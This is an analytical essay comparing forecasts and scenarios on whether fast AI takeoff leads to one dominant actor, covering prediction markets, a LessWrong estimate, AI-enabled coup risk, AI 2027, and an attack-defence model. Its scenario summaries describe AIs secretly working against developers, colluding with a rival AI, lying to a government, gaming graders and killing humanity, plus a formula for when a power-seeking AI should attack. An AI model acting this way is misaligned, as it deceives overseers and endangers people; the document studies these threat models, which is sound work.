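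The creator of Manifold's market is supposed to resolve it by his own judgement, with clarifications from Anthis, but neither man is likely to be alive in 2300. The creator of a larger market, Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, chose 2150 and left the decision to whoever moderates the site then. He thought 2050, the date of a similar Metaculus question, was plausibly too early for a correct answer, and that both dates were too late for anyone seeking a profit. The leading outcomes in that market were autonomous AI acting as "benevolent gods", at 38%, and a recognisable civilisation with great technical advances, at 36%. Either could involve one dominant actor or several, so the larger market doesn't help estimate how likely one actor is to dominate.

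The company questions close and resolve on 1 January 2036. In June 2026, Metaculus had a median date of February 2033 for the first general AI, so the five years after it would have ended in 2038, two years after the questions resolve. By late October the median had moved to November 2030, so the five years would end in November 2035, about eight weeks before the questions resolve. The same 6% could therefore describe quite different scenarios, depending on when a forecaster expects the first general AI.

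Pfau guessed that a third of the AI questions on Metaculus, and two-thirds of those on Manifold, are ambiguous enough to move his probability by more than ten points. He has no count to support this, but the singleton question would surely be among them. Even so, he thinks the Metaculus community deserves some deference on AI because of its track record, and that it has done better on the subject than the specially selected "superforecasters". The person who wrote the military question would basically accept the community figure for geopolitical questions that resolve soon. For some long-term ones, he would first want to know how people reached their answers, since the forecasting community has less of a track record over such periods. This is sensible advice, but it is hard to follow for the singleton question, which had three comments by November 2025, two years after it opened.

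### A question that depends on takeoff speed

None of these questions is conditional on takeoff speed. Metaculus has a separate question about speed, with far more participants. In October 2026, 357 forecasters gave a median of 28.1 months between "weak" AGI and the first superintelligent AI. They put a quarter of the probability below 8.45 months and a quarter above 117 months, or nearly ten years. At least half the probability therefore falls within Bostrom's moderate range, though the interval starts at weak AGI, which may come well before AI reaches human level.

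As with the LessWrong questions of 2020, separate forecasts of speed and domination don't give the chance of domination at each speed. If the chance of one dominant actor is 33% and the chance of a takeoff shorter than 8.45 months is 25%, domination could be certain after a short takeoff and 11% likely after a longer one. With the same two forecasts, it could also be impossible after a short takeoff and 44% likely after a longer one.

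Anthis's list comes closer because one person supplied all the numbers. He gives a 70% chance that takeoff will be slower than the midpoint of the "soft" versus "hard" debate as it stood in 2021. Even if every faster takeoff led to one superintelligence outgrowing all governments, that would account for only 30 points of the 75% chance he gives that outcome. The other 45 points must come from slower takeoffs, which implies a chance of at least 64% (45/70) if takeoff is slower. This is more than double the 30% that Kokotajlo gave for a soft takeoff and later stopped defending. However, Anthis's test is easier to meet, and he doesn't define his midpoint in months or years.

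His other entry on speed doesn't help because he seems to have recorded it in two incompatible ways. His main list gives a 77% chance of *less* than a year between AGI and superintelligence, but his change log shows the chance of *at least* a year falling from 77% to 67% in March 2026. If the log is correct, he must give domination at least a 63% chance after a gap of a year or more, whereas the main list's figure implies no minimum.

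A better question would put the speed into the condition. It could read:

> Suppose the first superintelligent AI appears [less than a month / one month to a year / one to ten years / more than ten years] after the first human-level AI. Five years after the superintelligent AI appears, will one company, state, coalition or AI system be able to impose its decisions on all the others, even if they act together?

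Forecasters would enter four probabilities, one for each takeoff length. Metaculus would score only the probability for the length that occurs and cancel the other three. "Less than a month" is a little wider than Bostrom's fast takeoff, and the split at one year divides his moderate range in two.

The rules would need to cover the cases that the existing questions handle poorly. Copies of one AI under different owners would count as separate actors unless someone could command them all. A treaty organisation would count as one actor if it could overrule every member by force. An actor that could dominate but chose not to would still count as dominant. Human extinction would need its own forecast because nobody would be left to resolve the question.

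Deciding when AI has reached human level is difficult. Another Manifold market, on whether superintelligence will follow AGI within six months, relies on monthly polls in which users vote on whether AGI exists yet. This avoids leaving the decision to one person, but the polls don't define AGI, and when the market opened, a third of respondents thought weak AGI already existed. A group of judges named in advance and given a written definition would probably produce more consistent dates. They could also judge whether one actor is able to overrule the rest, which economic statistics can't show.

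Each forecaster would also give the probability of each takeoff length, which would be enough to calculate an overall figure. Two forecasters whose overall figures were 30% and 60% could then compare their inputs one by one.

If a takeoff lasted more than ten years, forecasters would still have to wait at least fifteen years after human-level AI arrived to be scored. Metaculus could add questions that resolve sooner, such as how many months the second-placed developer needs to match the leader's best system. Forecasters would then build a track record on something that affects the outcome, and readers could give more weight to the long-range forecasts of those who did well.

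## A forecast built from parts: 17% unipolar, 25% multipolar, 58% catastrophe

The LessWrong post *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* calculates its forecast from three smaller estimates, so it is easier to check than a community forecast, which doesn't show how its members arrived at their numbers. It gives a 17% chance that one nation dominates, a 25% chance that several stay in balance, and a 58% chance of existential catastrophe, defined as humanity being destroyed or disempowered.

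### The three estimates

The author first estimates how likely the leading AI project is to pursue each of the two orders, then how likely each attempt is to avoid catastrophe. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| What the leading project attempts | Chance of this attempt | Chance it avoids catastrophe | Attempted, no catastrophe | Attempted, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
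| Unipolar outcome | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 (17%) | 1/2 (50%) |
| Multipolar outcome | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4 (25%) | 1/12 (8%) |

Six out of seven catastrophes in this forecast therefore follow an attempt at domination. The author expects these attempts to be more dangerous because a project racing to build superintelligence will cut corners on safety, and because the few people in charge might misuse the technology.

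The author says less about why an attempt at domination is twice as likely as the alternative. One reason may be that a multipolar outcome usually requires nuclear powers to trust each other, agree on rules and verify compliance. If superintelligence is only a few years away, they have little time to do this. Someone could accept this reasoning and still choose 50% instead of two-thirds.

An attempt at domination probably has to be secret, and the author thinks a state could hide a superintelligence for long enough. Foreign governments didn't inspect the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme until two years after a defector exposed it, and an AI project might need to placate other governments for only a few months. Secrecy is easier for governments that care less about personal freedom, because they are more willing to restrict researchers' movements and communications around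 the clock. This advantage may shrink as AI does more of the work and fewer people need to know the plan.

### A world that soon settles

All three estimates assume that AI will shift power between nations so quickly that the present balance can't last. One nation might become able to disable the others' armed forces, including their nuclear weapons, with minimal retaliation. The author expects the world to settle into a lasting order soon after the first superintelligence, if not before, and gives a 50% chance that this happens by the end of 2031. A global moratorium or mutual threats of sabotage might delay superintelligence, but not by more than a few decades. A nuclear war might set civilisation back by centuries, but the survivors would probably then face a similar choice.

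*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* makes much the same assumption. It argues that once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow until it produces a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Kokotajlo's correction is a reason for caution about this claim, because the number of ideas the leader has and its rival lacks can grow even as the time the rival needs to catch up shrinks.

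The 17% is therefore close to the probability that one nation would dominate if AI shifts power quickly, but the author doesn't give separate figures for fast, moderate and slow takeoff. Suppose a reader accepts the 17%, thinks there is a 60% chance of such a quick shift, and thinks one nation would dominate in 5% of the other futures. The reader's overall probability that one nation dominates would then be about 12%.

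One commenter objected that the post seems to assume a nation will gain a decisive strategic advantage before AI becomes an existential danger. Rivals would have to realise they had lost and give in, or lose a war so quickly that it never became nuclear. Otherwise, developers would have to keep a superintelligence under control until the balance of power had shifted.

The author replied that the post does not claim a human faction is likely to get a DSA before an AI takes over. The most likely result, at about 58%, is that AI takes over while nations compete or fail to coordinate. A nation could gain a DSA if its project had a large secret lead and knew how to control superintelligence, but the author called this combination unlikely. The commenter accepted that the condition had been there all along, though the post had not made it clear.

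The reply answers the objection but exposes a gap in the calculation. The table counts every attempt at domination that avoids catastrophe as a success, but a project can control its AI, lack the lead it needs to dominate, and fail without a catastrophe. In one of the author's multipolar stories, a state secretly tries to gain a DSA, gets caught, and has to join a multinational project. If half of the non-catastrophic attempts ended like this, the chance of a unipolar outcome would fall from 17% to 8%, and the chance of a multipolar one would rise from 25% to 33%.

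### How classification moves the answer

If we exclude catastrophe, the unipolar share is about 40% (17 of the remaining 42 percentage points). This is the figure to compare with forecasts that assume humanity survives and keeps control of its future.

The author counts an AI takeover as a catastrophe even if a single AI ends up in charge, but the definition used here treats that outcome as unipolar, just as it would if one state dominated. If every catastrophe were a takeover by a single AI, the probability of a unipolar outcome would rise from 17% to 75%. If half of them were, it would be 46%. The author doesn't say how many AI systems would be involved, so either figure fits the estimates.

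The 25% for multipolar outcomes is also open to question, because two of the stories behind it may not be multipolar. In one, the nuclear powers move all frontier AI development into a single complex of data centres, with inspections to catch cheating, and build a superintelligence that serves all their governments. Together they would form a coalition that nobody could resist, or a singleton by agreement. In the other, a nation gains a DSA and uses its superintelligence to give all humans a roughly equal say in the future. This doesn't fit the forecast's definition of a multipolar outcome, under which no nation has a DSA, though it fits the view that the world becomes multipolar if the leader gives up the means of domination.

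To see how much these choices matter, suppose (with invented numbers) that 10 of the 25 percentage points for multipolar outcomes come from joint projects and 5 from leaders who give up a DSA.

| What counts | Probability |
|---|---|
| One nation dominates | 17% |
| One nation gains a DSA, whether or not it keeps it | 22% |
| One nation or a joint project dominates | 27% |
| One nation dominates, given no catastrophe | 40% |
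| One nation or one AI dominates, if every catastrophe is a takeover by one AI | 75% |
| One nation, one AI or a joint project dominates, on the same condition | 85% |

A single person could give any of these answers without changing their mind about what will happen.

### Which estimate matters most

The next table shows the results of raising the author's three estimates one at a time, each by ten percentage points. The last column counts every catastrophe as unipolar, again assuming that each one is a takeover by a single AI.

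| Change | Unipolar | Multipolar | Catastrophe | Unipolar, including AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 16.7% | 25.0% | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Attempt at domination more likely (67% to 77%) | 19.2% | 17.5% | 63.3% | 82.5% |
| Attempt at domination safer (25% to 35%) | 23.3% | 25.0% | 51.7% | 75.0% |
| Attempt at a multipolar outcome safer (75% to 85%) | 16.7% | 28.3% | 55.0% | 71.7% |

The author's 17% depends most on how safe an attempt at domination is. If such attempts never ended in catastrophe, the chance of a unipolar outcome would be 67%. If the leading project were certain to attempt domination, but the attempt were as dangerous as the author thinks, the chance would be only 25%. A forecaster who is optimistic about controlling superintelligence should therefore give a figure much higher than 17%, even if they agree with the author about geopolitics.

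This reverses if AI takeovers count as unipolar. Whether an attempt at domination is safe then makes no difference to the unipolar total, because either the nation or its AI ends up in charge. The total depends most on whether the leading project attempts domination.

### Seizing one country

Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, has estimated the chance of a narrower event: an AI-enabled coup in the United States, by which he means a few people using AI to seize power illegitimately. In an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he guessed that there is about a 10% chance of this within 30 years. Without AI, he would have put the chance of a coup at around 2%.

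He declined to give a figure for the next five years. He said he sees a risk in that time only because AI might automate AI research and cause an intelligence explosion. In the sequence he described, this automation happens within three years, a few people control superintelligence a year later, and they take power a year after that. His short-term worry therefore depends on a fast or moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, but he didn't say how much of the 10% depends on one.

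Some of the risk of a coup probably doesn't depend on takeoff speed. A president could insist that military robots obey him personally, and Davidson said this danger would remain even if there were a hundred AI companies of similar ability. On AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), he added that such a president would not need a brilliant AI strategist, because the plan is obvious. Takeoff speed matters more if the plotters rely on having far better AI than anyone else. Davidson imagines the heads of a leading project secretly diverting 1% of its computing power to working out how to seize control, with millions of superintelligent systems doing a month of research every day.

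A coup in one country is not a unipolar outcome. *AI-enabled coups* suggests, however, that somebody who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the leading AI country first. The chance of domination by this route is:

P(coup in the United States) × P(world domination, given the coup)

Davidson gives only the first of these. If the second were 30%, the result would be 3%, and it can't exceed 10% whatever the second is. This calculation leaves out coups in other countries and the possibility that the United States comes to dominate under a lawful government.

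We can't simply add the 3% to the 17% in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, because the 17% may already include cases where a state's leaders took power in a coup. On AXRP, Davidson described how a president might stage a coup with AI he wrongly believes to be loyal, and later lose power to it. Davidson would count this as a coup, while the LessWrong post would count it as a catastrophe.

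Earlier in the Cognitive Revolution interview, the host asked whether one chief executive could plausibly end up in control of the world, and Davidson answered "A hundred percent". He meant that it was possible, so the figure is not a forecast.

### Outgrowing the rest

The percentages in Davidson's work on economic dominance are mostly shares of world output, not probabilities. In the same interview he called it "very likely" that the United States would exceed 90% of world output if it kept exclusive control of smarter-than-human AI, but he gave no probability that it would keep that control.

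The United States now produces about 25% of world output. Davidson starts from wages, which make up about half of output everywhere. If American AI and robots replaced all workers worldwide, and American companies collected their wages, the American share would rise to 62.5% (25% plus half of the other 75%). But Davidson acknowledges that China is well ahead in robots. If American AI replaced only mental work, and that work accounted for 30% of output, the low end of his range, the American share would be 47.5%.

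Half is an important threshold because of how he expects economies to grow. When machines can do all work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, so a larger economy grows faster. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he models this with the equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k sets the pace of growth. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and the rest of the world, trading together, has 40%. If neither side trades with the other or copies its technology, the leading bloc has 67% of world output when its economy has doubled, 86% when it has grown tenfold and 98% when it has grown a hundredfold. A country that starts with less than half of world output falls behind, provided the others trade with each other.

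Changing k changes the dates but not these shares. In the model, dominance depends on growth continuing to accelerate, so a slow takeoff can end in the same dominance as a fast one. In reality, a longer takeoff gives other countries more time to copy the leader's technology. Davidson expects a lot of copying by default because most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI might direct German workers in German factories to build robots, but the robots would be in Germany. He is "pretty unsure" whether this would keep an American-led bloc below 90%.

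### The first project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) comes closest to a full breakdown of the unipolar case, but it gives no numbers. It argues that whoever runs the first project to build AGI will probably have the final say over how its AI behaves. If AGI then quickly leads to superintelligence, the project could automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival. It would then be a world government in practice, unless it chose to hand power back.

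How likely one project is to dominate depends on how fast its AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts and how little the project depends on outsiders. A project whose AI improved enormously in a month would gain less power if it then stalled, or if it needed another country's chips to continue. Forethought calls an intelligence explosion "fairly likely" and says nobody can rule out a very fast, sustained and concentrated one. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, another Forethought article, lists a global concentration of power among the events that could shape the future permanently, but its author is "not very confident" that such events will happen.

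The type of organisation matters too. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government starts with far more force and can take it over. A project run by one government avoids this problem, but other countries might threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it shared its AI. A consortium of governments would have fewer opponents and more military power, and might control the whole chip supply chain. Forethought therefore thinks a consortium would be the hardest for other countries to keep in check. The LessWrong post, however, counts a joint project of the nuclear powers as multipolar.

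## Scenario exercises that vary speed and concentration

Scenario writers describe possible futures step by step, including how a lead in AI turns into power over everyone else. The scenarios below have no probabilities, but readers can check whether the lead, the speed and the outcome in each one are consistent. The most detailed is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander published in April 2025.

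### A lead of two months in AI 2027

The front-runner in the story is an invented American company called OpenBrain, whose competitors start out three to nine months behind. By July 2027, the other American companies' AI is nearly as good as OpenBrain's was in January, so they are still about six months behind. China's leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model in February 2027, and by August DeepCent is only two months behind.

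In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of the best programmers faster and more cheaply, in March 2027. It has superintelligence by December, and a nine-month takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale. AI 2027 says the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so that year's progress might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

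AI 2027 measures the speed of research against what humans would achieve alone. In early 2026, OpenBrain's AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, so a six-month lead equals nine months of human-only research. By August 2027 the multiplier is 25, and a two-month lead equals up to four years. OpenBrain's lead has shrunk by two-thirds in calendar time but grown about fivefold in research progress. Kokotajlo missed this distinction in 2019.

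There are two reasons to treat the four-year figure with caution. First, the multiplier covers only algorithms. Computing power keeps growing at its normal rate, so overall progress speeds up by about half as much. Second, progress might run out. If human researchers would have hit diminishing returns after five to ten years, researchers working 100 times as fast would hit them after 18 to 37 days. If the leader got stuck there, a rival two months behind would catch up about two months later.

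*Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), praises the scenario overall but argues that it starts with too large a lead. It calls the idea of a front-runner with competitors at least three months behind "very wrong", because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are close together. It also predicts that researchers who change jobs will keep carrying ideas between companies. The AI Futures Project expects the gaps to widen as the leader's own AI speeds up its research. At 25 times the ordinary pace, a two-week lead would still be worth about a year of ordinary progress, but a one-year advantage in algorithms seems much less likely to let one company dominate than a four-year one.

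### How each ending produces one dominant actor

In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, researchers at a fictional company called OpenBrain find signs in the autumn of 2027 that their latest AI, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. The scenario has two endings, one in which the committee votes 6–4 to continue and another in which it votes 6–4 to slow down.

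| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Time from superhuman coder to superintelligence | 9 months | 13 months |
| DeepCent's position at the end of 2027 | About three months behind | Roughly level |
| Other American companies | Trail OpenBrain | Merge into OpenBrain under government pressure |
| How the rivalry with China ends | American and Chinese AIs secretly agree on a joint successor | The same, but the American AI gets most of the resources |
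| Who is in charge in 2030 | The joint successor, which kills humanity | A world government under US control |

In the race ending, some committee members want to stop using Agent-4, but the US lead is short and a pause might let China overtake. Agent-4 stays in use and designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's aims instead of OpenBrain's. Agent-5 wins the trust of officials and takes over more and more of their work. By early 2028 DeepCent also has a mildly superhuman AI, which has its own hidden aims. The two AIs negotiate what looks to humans like a peace treaty and design a successor, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Consensus-1 has no rival, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

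In the slowdown, OpenBrain loses its lead by going back to a weaker AI whose reasoning people can read. It recovers because the President effectively shuts down the AI projects of the five next-largest American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, against DeepCent's 10%. By February 2028, OpenBrain's AI makes research 200 times as fast and DeepCent's makes it 150 times as fast.

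If both companies started level and kept up those speeds for two months, OpenBrain would pull ahead by about eight years' worth of ordinary research, which DeepCent could do in only twenty days. The United States therefore has the better AI but little time to use it before China has something similar. The two AIs again make a deal. This time the American AI is loyal to its makers and tells them what it has agreed to, while the Chinese AI lies to the Chinese government and later helps overthrow it.

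Both endings are unipolar, but neither follows Bostrom's argument, in which the leader wins by finishing its takeoff before anyone else begins. Superintelligence arrives much sooner than the factories, robots and weapons needed to dominate. In the race ending, about two and a half years pass between superintelligence and the attack on humanity, roughly ten times OpenBrain's lead. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI systems built by rival countries can make binding agreements with each other. If they couldn't, or if each remained loyal to its own government, the same lead and speed might end in war or a stand-off.

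The AI Futures Project draws a stronger conclusion in its summary of the scenario. It expects the leading country to gain a decisive advantage by default, so the race ends in war, a deal or "effective surrender". That may be right if the lead is longer or the leader can build weapons faster, but in the scenario China's AI is strong enough to get something in return for its cooperation.

The slowdown ending also leaves open who controls the winner. The enlarged committee has 10 to 20 members, about half of them technology executives and half government officials, including the President. AI 2027 describes it as plausible that the committee gives up its power to Congress and eventually to the public, and equally plausible that some members purge the others and keep power indefinitely. Both outcomes are unipolar, because even a democratic American government is a single dominant actor if nobody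 can resist it.

### What the authors think of the odds

*AI 2027* gives no probability for either ending. The team wrote the race ending first, as the most plausible continuation. They also wanted to describe a more hopeful future, so they wrote a second ending by asking what would most likely keep humans in control from the same starting point. On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team accepted a less likely story to get specific hypotheses.

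MIRI's essay calls the race ending the only realistic one and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". Someone who agrees should expect AI rather than an American committee to end up in charge, but has no reason to think a multipolar world is more likely. The disagreement is about whether people can control superintelligence.

Uncertainty about speed matters more for the number of actors. In the simple model used earlier for Bostrom's argument, a median lead of three months gives the front-runner a 12.5% chance of winning a nine-month takeoff. The chance rises to 66% if the takeoff is five times faster and falls to practically zero if it is five times slower, and the authors consider both speeds plausible. The scenario's two endings explore only the middle of that range.

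A July 2025 update to AI 2027 delayed its median forecast for a superhuman coder by a year and a half, though it kept 2027 as a serious possibility. A later arrival would give rivals and governments more time to prepare, but wouldn't in itself make takeoff slower.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026. He helped write the scenario, so he isn't a neutral judge. A correct prediction about coding agents is also evidence about the technology, but only weak evidence about who will dominate. His earlier summary, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, says that China steals the leading model and keeps "near-parity". This fits the bargaining in both endings better than a runaway American victory does.

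### A slower takeoff with several companies

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes what the team thinks governments should do, not what it expects them to do. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and several companies in several countries approach it slowly. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

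One part of the plan would directly reduce the leader's advantage by opening up research. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes the proposal as "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research." This would remove the accumulated secret ideas that let a project pull ahead in Kokotajlo's toy model, so the leader's remaining advantages would be computers, staff and existing AI systems. In *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, Buteau places more emphasis on the computers. He reads the plan as, in effect, a treaty on computing power, because he argues that voluntary promises by companies would not be enough.

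Economic growth would be fast despite the delay. According to a footnote that a reader quoted under the announcement, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, add that only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan evidently assumes that power can stay spread out through an enormous economic upheaval, as long as no project is allowed to race through the last stages of AI research.

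In *AI 2040*, the agreement both slows AI down and keeps several companies competing, so the plan is not evidence that a slow takeoff would be multipolar without such a deal. If a shortage of computers slowed the takeoff just as much, one government could still buy most of them. A deal may also hold back AI that researchers already know how to build, so if a country withdrew in 2035, the rest of the takeoff might be very fast.

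A reader of the announcement also objected that, among the plan's many possibilities, they found none in which the US government takes over the AI companies. A candidate might win votes by promising a takeover, because voters dislike the companies and the government already has legal powers it could use. This would leave one American project facing one Chinese project. There would still be two rival states, but a single theft, breakthrough or broken promise could then decide which one dominates.

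### Speed and concentration on separate axes

In *AI 2027*, only one actor dominates at the end, and in *AI 2040*, a slower pace goes with more actors. *The future of AI*, five scenarios published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, treats speed and concentration as separate variables. In its scenarios, progress is either fast, because AI automates AI research, or gradual, because it levels off and companies turn to narrower products. Development is either centralised under one dominant actor or spread among several competitors.

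The Centre for Future Generations built the scenarios in steps from August 2024 to April 2025, and outside experts commented on the drafts in structured sessions. The Centre also exchanged informal feedback with other scenario writers, including the AI Futures Project, so the two exercises aren't fully independent. Each of the five scenarios has two endings. The endings range from a new "AI winter", in which investors lose interest, to an intelligence explosion.

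In the "Plateau" scenario, AI companies run short of good training data, and their systems learn to trick automated graders instead of mastering tasks. In early 2027, the leading company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt with five times as much computing power as anyone has publicly used. In one ending, the result is disappointing, AI shares collapse, and cheap models are widespread by 2029. Nobody dominates, though the largest companies survive the crash best.

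In the other ending, FrontierAI's attempt succeeds. Rivals hire away its researchers and learn its method. Four months later, a company called OmniAI has a comparable model, which it lets anyone download. Volunteers remove the safeguards by December 2027, criminals use the model for mass hacking, and governments ban the open release of large models. FrontierAI's four-month lead is longer than OpenBrain's in August 2027, but it brings no lasting power because research isn't speeding up, so the lead is worth only four months of research at the ordinary pace.

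In a second scenario, "Big AI", power becomes concentrated even though AI agents, while very useful, still need people to supervise them. Progress depends mainly on access to computers, and China falls behind for lack of hardware. After a series of crises over faked videos in 2027, the United States moves towards restricting open models, while investors push companies to keep their systems closed. In one of the two endings, a handful of companies become so powerful that even governments can't challenge them.

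This outcome is still multipolar unless the companies act together or one of them can overrule the others. But public fear of misuse is a cause of concentration in "Big AI" that Bostrom's argument leaves out. In both "Big AI" and the second ending of "Plateau", governments restrict open models because people have abused AI, which helps the companies that already sell closed ones. This doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion in either story.

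This design varies speed and concentration separately, so fast progress can occur with one dominant developer or with several, and a single winner can't be part of the definition of fast takeoff. This doesn't show that the two variables are unrelated, because scenario writers can describe every combination even if one of them would almost never occur in the real world. But they have to explain what keeps several developers level during rapid progress. For example, rivals might share the same discoveries or steal each other's models within days. Readers can then judge how likely those conditions are.

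### What a growing lead requires

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, from late 2025, links speed and concentration by claiming that the leader's advantage can only grow once AI has automated AI research. Countries that expect this to end in a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) have a strong reason to race. The conclusion depends on several premises, and *AI 2027* is a useful check on them because it puts numbers on similar events.

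The first premise is that AI can automate whatever limits the speed of research. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast because coding was just one of the constraints. By September, Agent-4 is also better than any human at choosing experiments, but the computing power needed to run them still limits its progress. If computing power is the main bottleneck, the actor with the most of it has the advantage, and that may not be the actor with the best AI.

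The leader must also gain ideas faster than its rivals can steal or copy them. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent steals a model that OpenBrain had kept secret, which helps cut OpenBrain's lead from six months to two. Better security and a large advantage in computing power then let OpenBrain pull away again, as the argument predicts. The claim that the leader's advantage can only grow is therefore too strong unless the leader can protect its models before the race becomes decisive.

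Progress also has to continue long enough that the leader doesn't stall at a limit where the followers can catch up. The last premise is that better AI leads to usable military power before the followers have similar AI. This step is slow in *AI 2027*, where the robot economy takes about a year to double and DeepCent is only a few months behind. A cyberattack that disabled the other side's data centres would need no new factories, so the premise is more plausible if cyberweapons alone are enough to dominate.

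Someone who accepts all of these premises should expect a race under fast or moderate takeoff to end in a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Rejecting the premise about copying gives reason to expect several strong competitors, even if AI does all the research.

### Why the share of endings is not a probability

Both endings of *AI 2027* leave one actor in charge, but they were chosen as continuations of the same story, with the same leading company and the same Chinese rival, so they don't imply a 100% chance of a unipolar outcome. The Centre for Future Generations presents its scenarios as a way to see how different assumptions create different problems for governments, not as a prediction of one outcome, and it picked them partly for variety. If four of its ten endings had one dominant actor, the 40% would reflect the writers' choices, not the probability of that outcome.

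Tabletop exercises, in which people play the roles of governments and companies, look more like experiments because nobody writes the ending in advance. The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 of them for *AI 2027*, but the scenario doesn't report how many ended with one dominant actor. Even a full count would be hard to interpret. If one actor came to dominate in 15 of 25 games, chance alone could move that 60% by about 19 percentage points in either direction. The result would also depend on the leader's starting advantage and the speed of progress, which the organisers choose, and on which attacks succeed, which a referee decides. If every game began with a six-month lead, the result could at most estimate how often one actor would dominate in worlds with such a lead.

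Games could still help test whether takeoff speed matters if the organisers varied only the speed. Half the groups would play a six-month takeoff and half a five-year one, with the same lead, the same rules and randomly assigned players. If one actor dominated in 30% of games at one speed and 60% at the other, detecting the difference reliably would take about 40 games at each speed. The results would be evidence about how people behave under time pressure, such as whether they negotiate or strike first, but not about whether superintelligence can disable nuclear weapons, since the referee would decide that.

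A written scenario has a different use, because it lays out a definite sequence of events that others can watch for. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing such signs in advance and changing plans when they appear. For example, they would revise assumptions about long timelines if AI automated more than half of AI research. For domination, *AI 2027* suggests watching the gap in months between the first and second projects, the leader's share of the world's computing power, and whether a government merges its AI companies. If the gap keeps shrinking after AI has taken over most research, the leader will have to turn its advantage into power even faster than OpenBrain did.

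## Factors other than speed: intentions, deterrence and cooperation

Both endings of *AI 2027* depend more on a bargain between two AI systems than on how quickly either became superintelligent. In the basic model of *The polarity problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the length of the takeoff has no effect on whether one AI comes to dominate. The outcome depends instead on how long it takes to prepare an attack and a defence, and on how far apart the AIs are.

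### A model of attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely a unipolar outcome is once there is at least one AI that plans strategically and seeks power. Their basic model has two such AIs, a leader and a follower. The leader prepares an attack that would permanently disable the follower, and the follower prepares a defence that would stop it. The leader wins if:

attack time < lag + defence time

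The lag is how much later the follower begins its takeoff. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3, and the lag is 15 days. The follower's defence is ready 18 days after the leader finishes its takeoff, so the attack comes too late. If the lag were 60 days, the leader could attack a month before the follower finished its takeoff. The length of the takeoff doesn't affect the outcome because it delays the attack and the defence equally.

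Bostrom compares the lead with the length of the takeoff, whereas this model compares it with how much longer an attack takes to prepare than a defence. The formula used earlier to illustrate his argument also applies here. If the median lead is six months, the leader wins 71% of the time when an attack takes three months longer to prepare, and 25% of the time when it takes a year longer.

Takeoff length cancels out only if both AIs take equally long. Suppose the follower gets through its takeoff 20% faster because it can copy the leader. This saves two days in a ten-day takeoff, but a year in a five-year takeoff, which would eliminate most leads. The model also assumes that timing alone decides whether an attack works, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reject Bostrom's claim that the leader benefits if takeoff speeds up near the end. They concede that the shape of the takeoff would matter if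 a more capable attacker had a better chance of success. That seems likely, since a defence that would stop an equal might not stop an AI a hundred times as capable.

Their probabilities are worked examples, not forecasts. Someone confident that the lag will be months and that attacks and defences will take days would get at least a 92% chance of a unipolar outcome. With average times of 30, 3 and 15 days, as above, the chance is about 0.3%. It is so low partly because they assume a standard deviation of only 3 days for both the attack time and the lag. If both standard deviations were 10 days, the same averages would give about 20%.

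Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that an attack will probably take less time than a defence, and less time than the lag. Either would be enough for the leader to win. Their evidence comes from computer security. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. The defender has only a 1% chance of fixing the flaw the attacker found. If each finds 50, the attacker almost certainly has one that the defender missed. The defender is safe only after finding nearly all of them, so heavy investment might eventually favour defence. AI that searches code cheaply could help developers reach that point, especially if they can use it before an attacker can.

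### When the leader would attack

A leader that could win might still hold back. If p is its estimate of the chance of success, it should attack when:

p > (value of not attacking − value of failing) / (value of winning − value of failing)

Suppose a leading AI values winning at 100, leaving its rival alone at 50 and a failed attack at 40. It should attack if it thinks its chance of success is above 17%. If failure would destroy it, an outcome it values at 0, the threshold rises to 50%. A failed attack might also lead other AIs to retaliate or refuse to trade. But restraint is risky too, since the rival may later overtake the leader and attack it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that a leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

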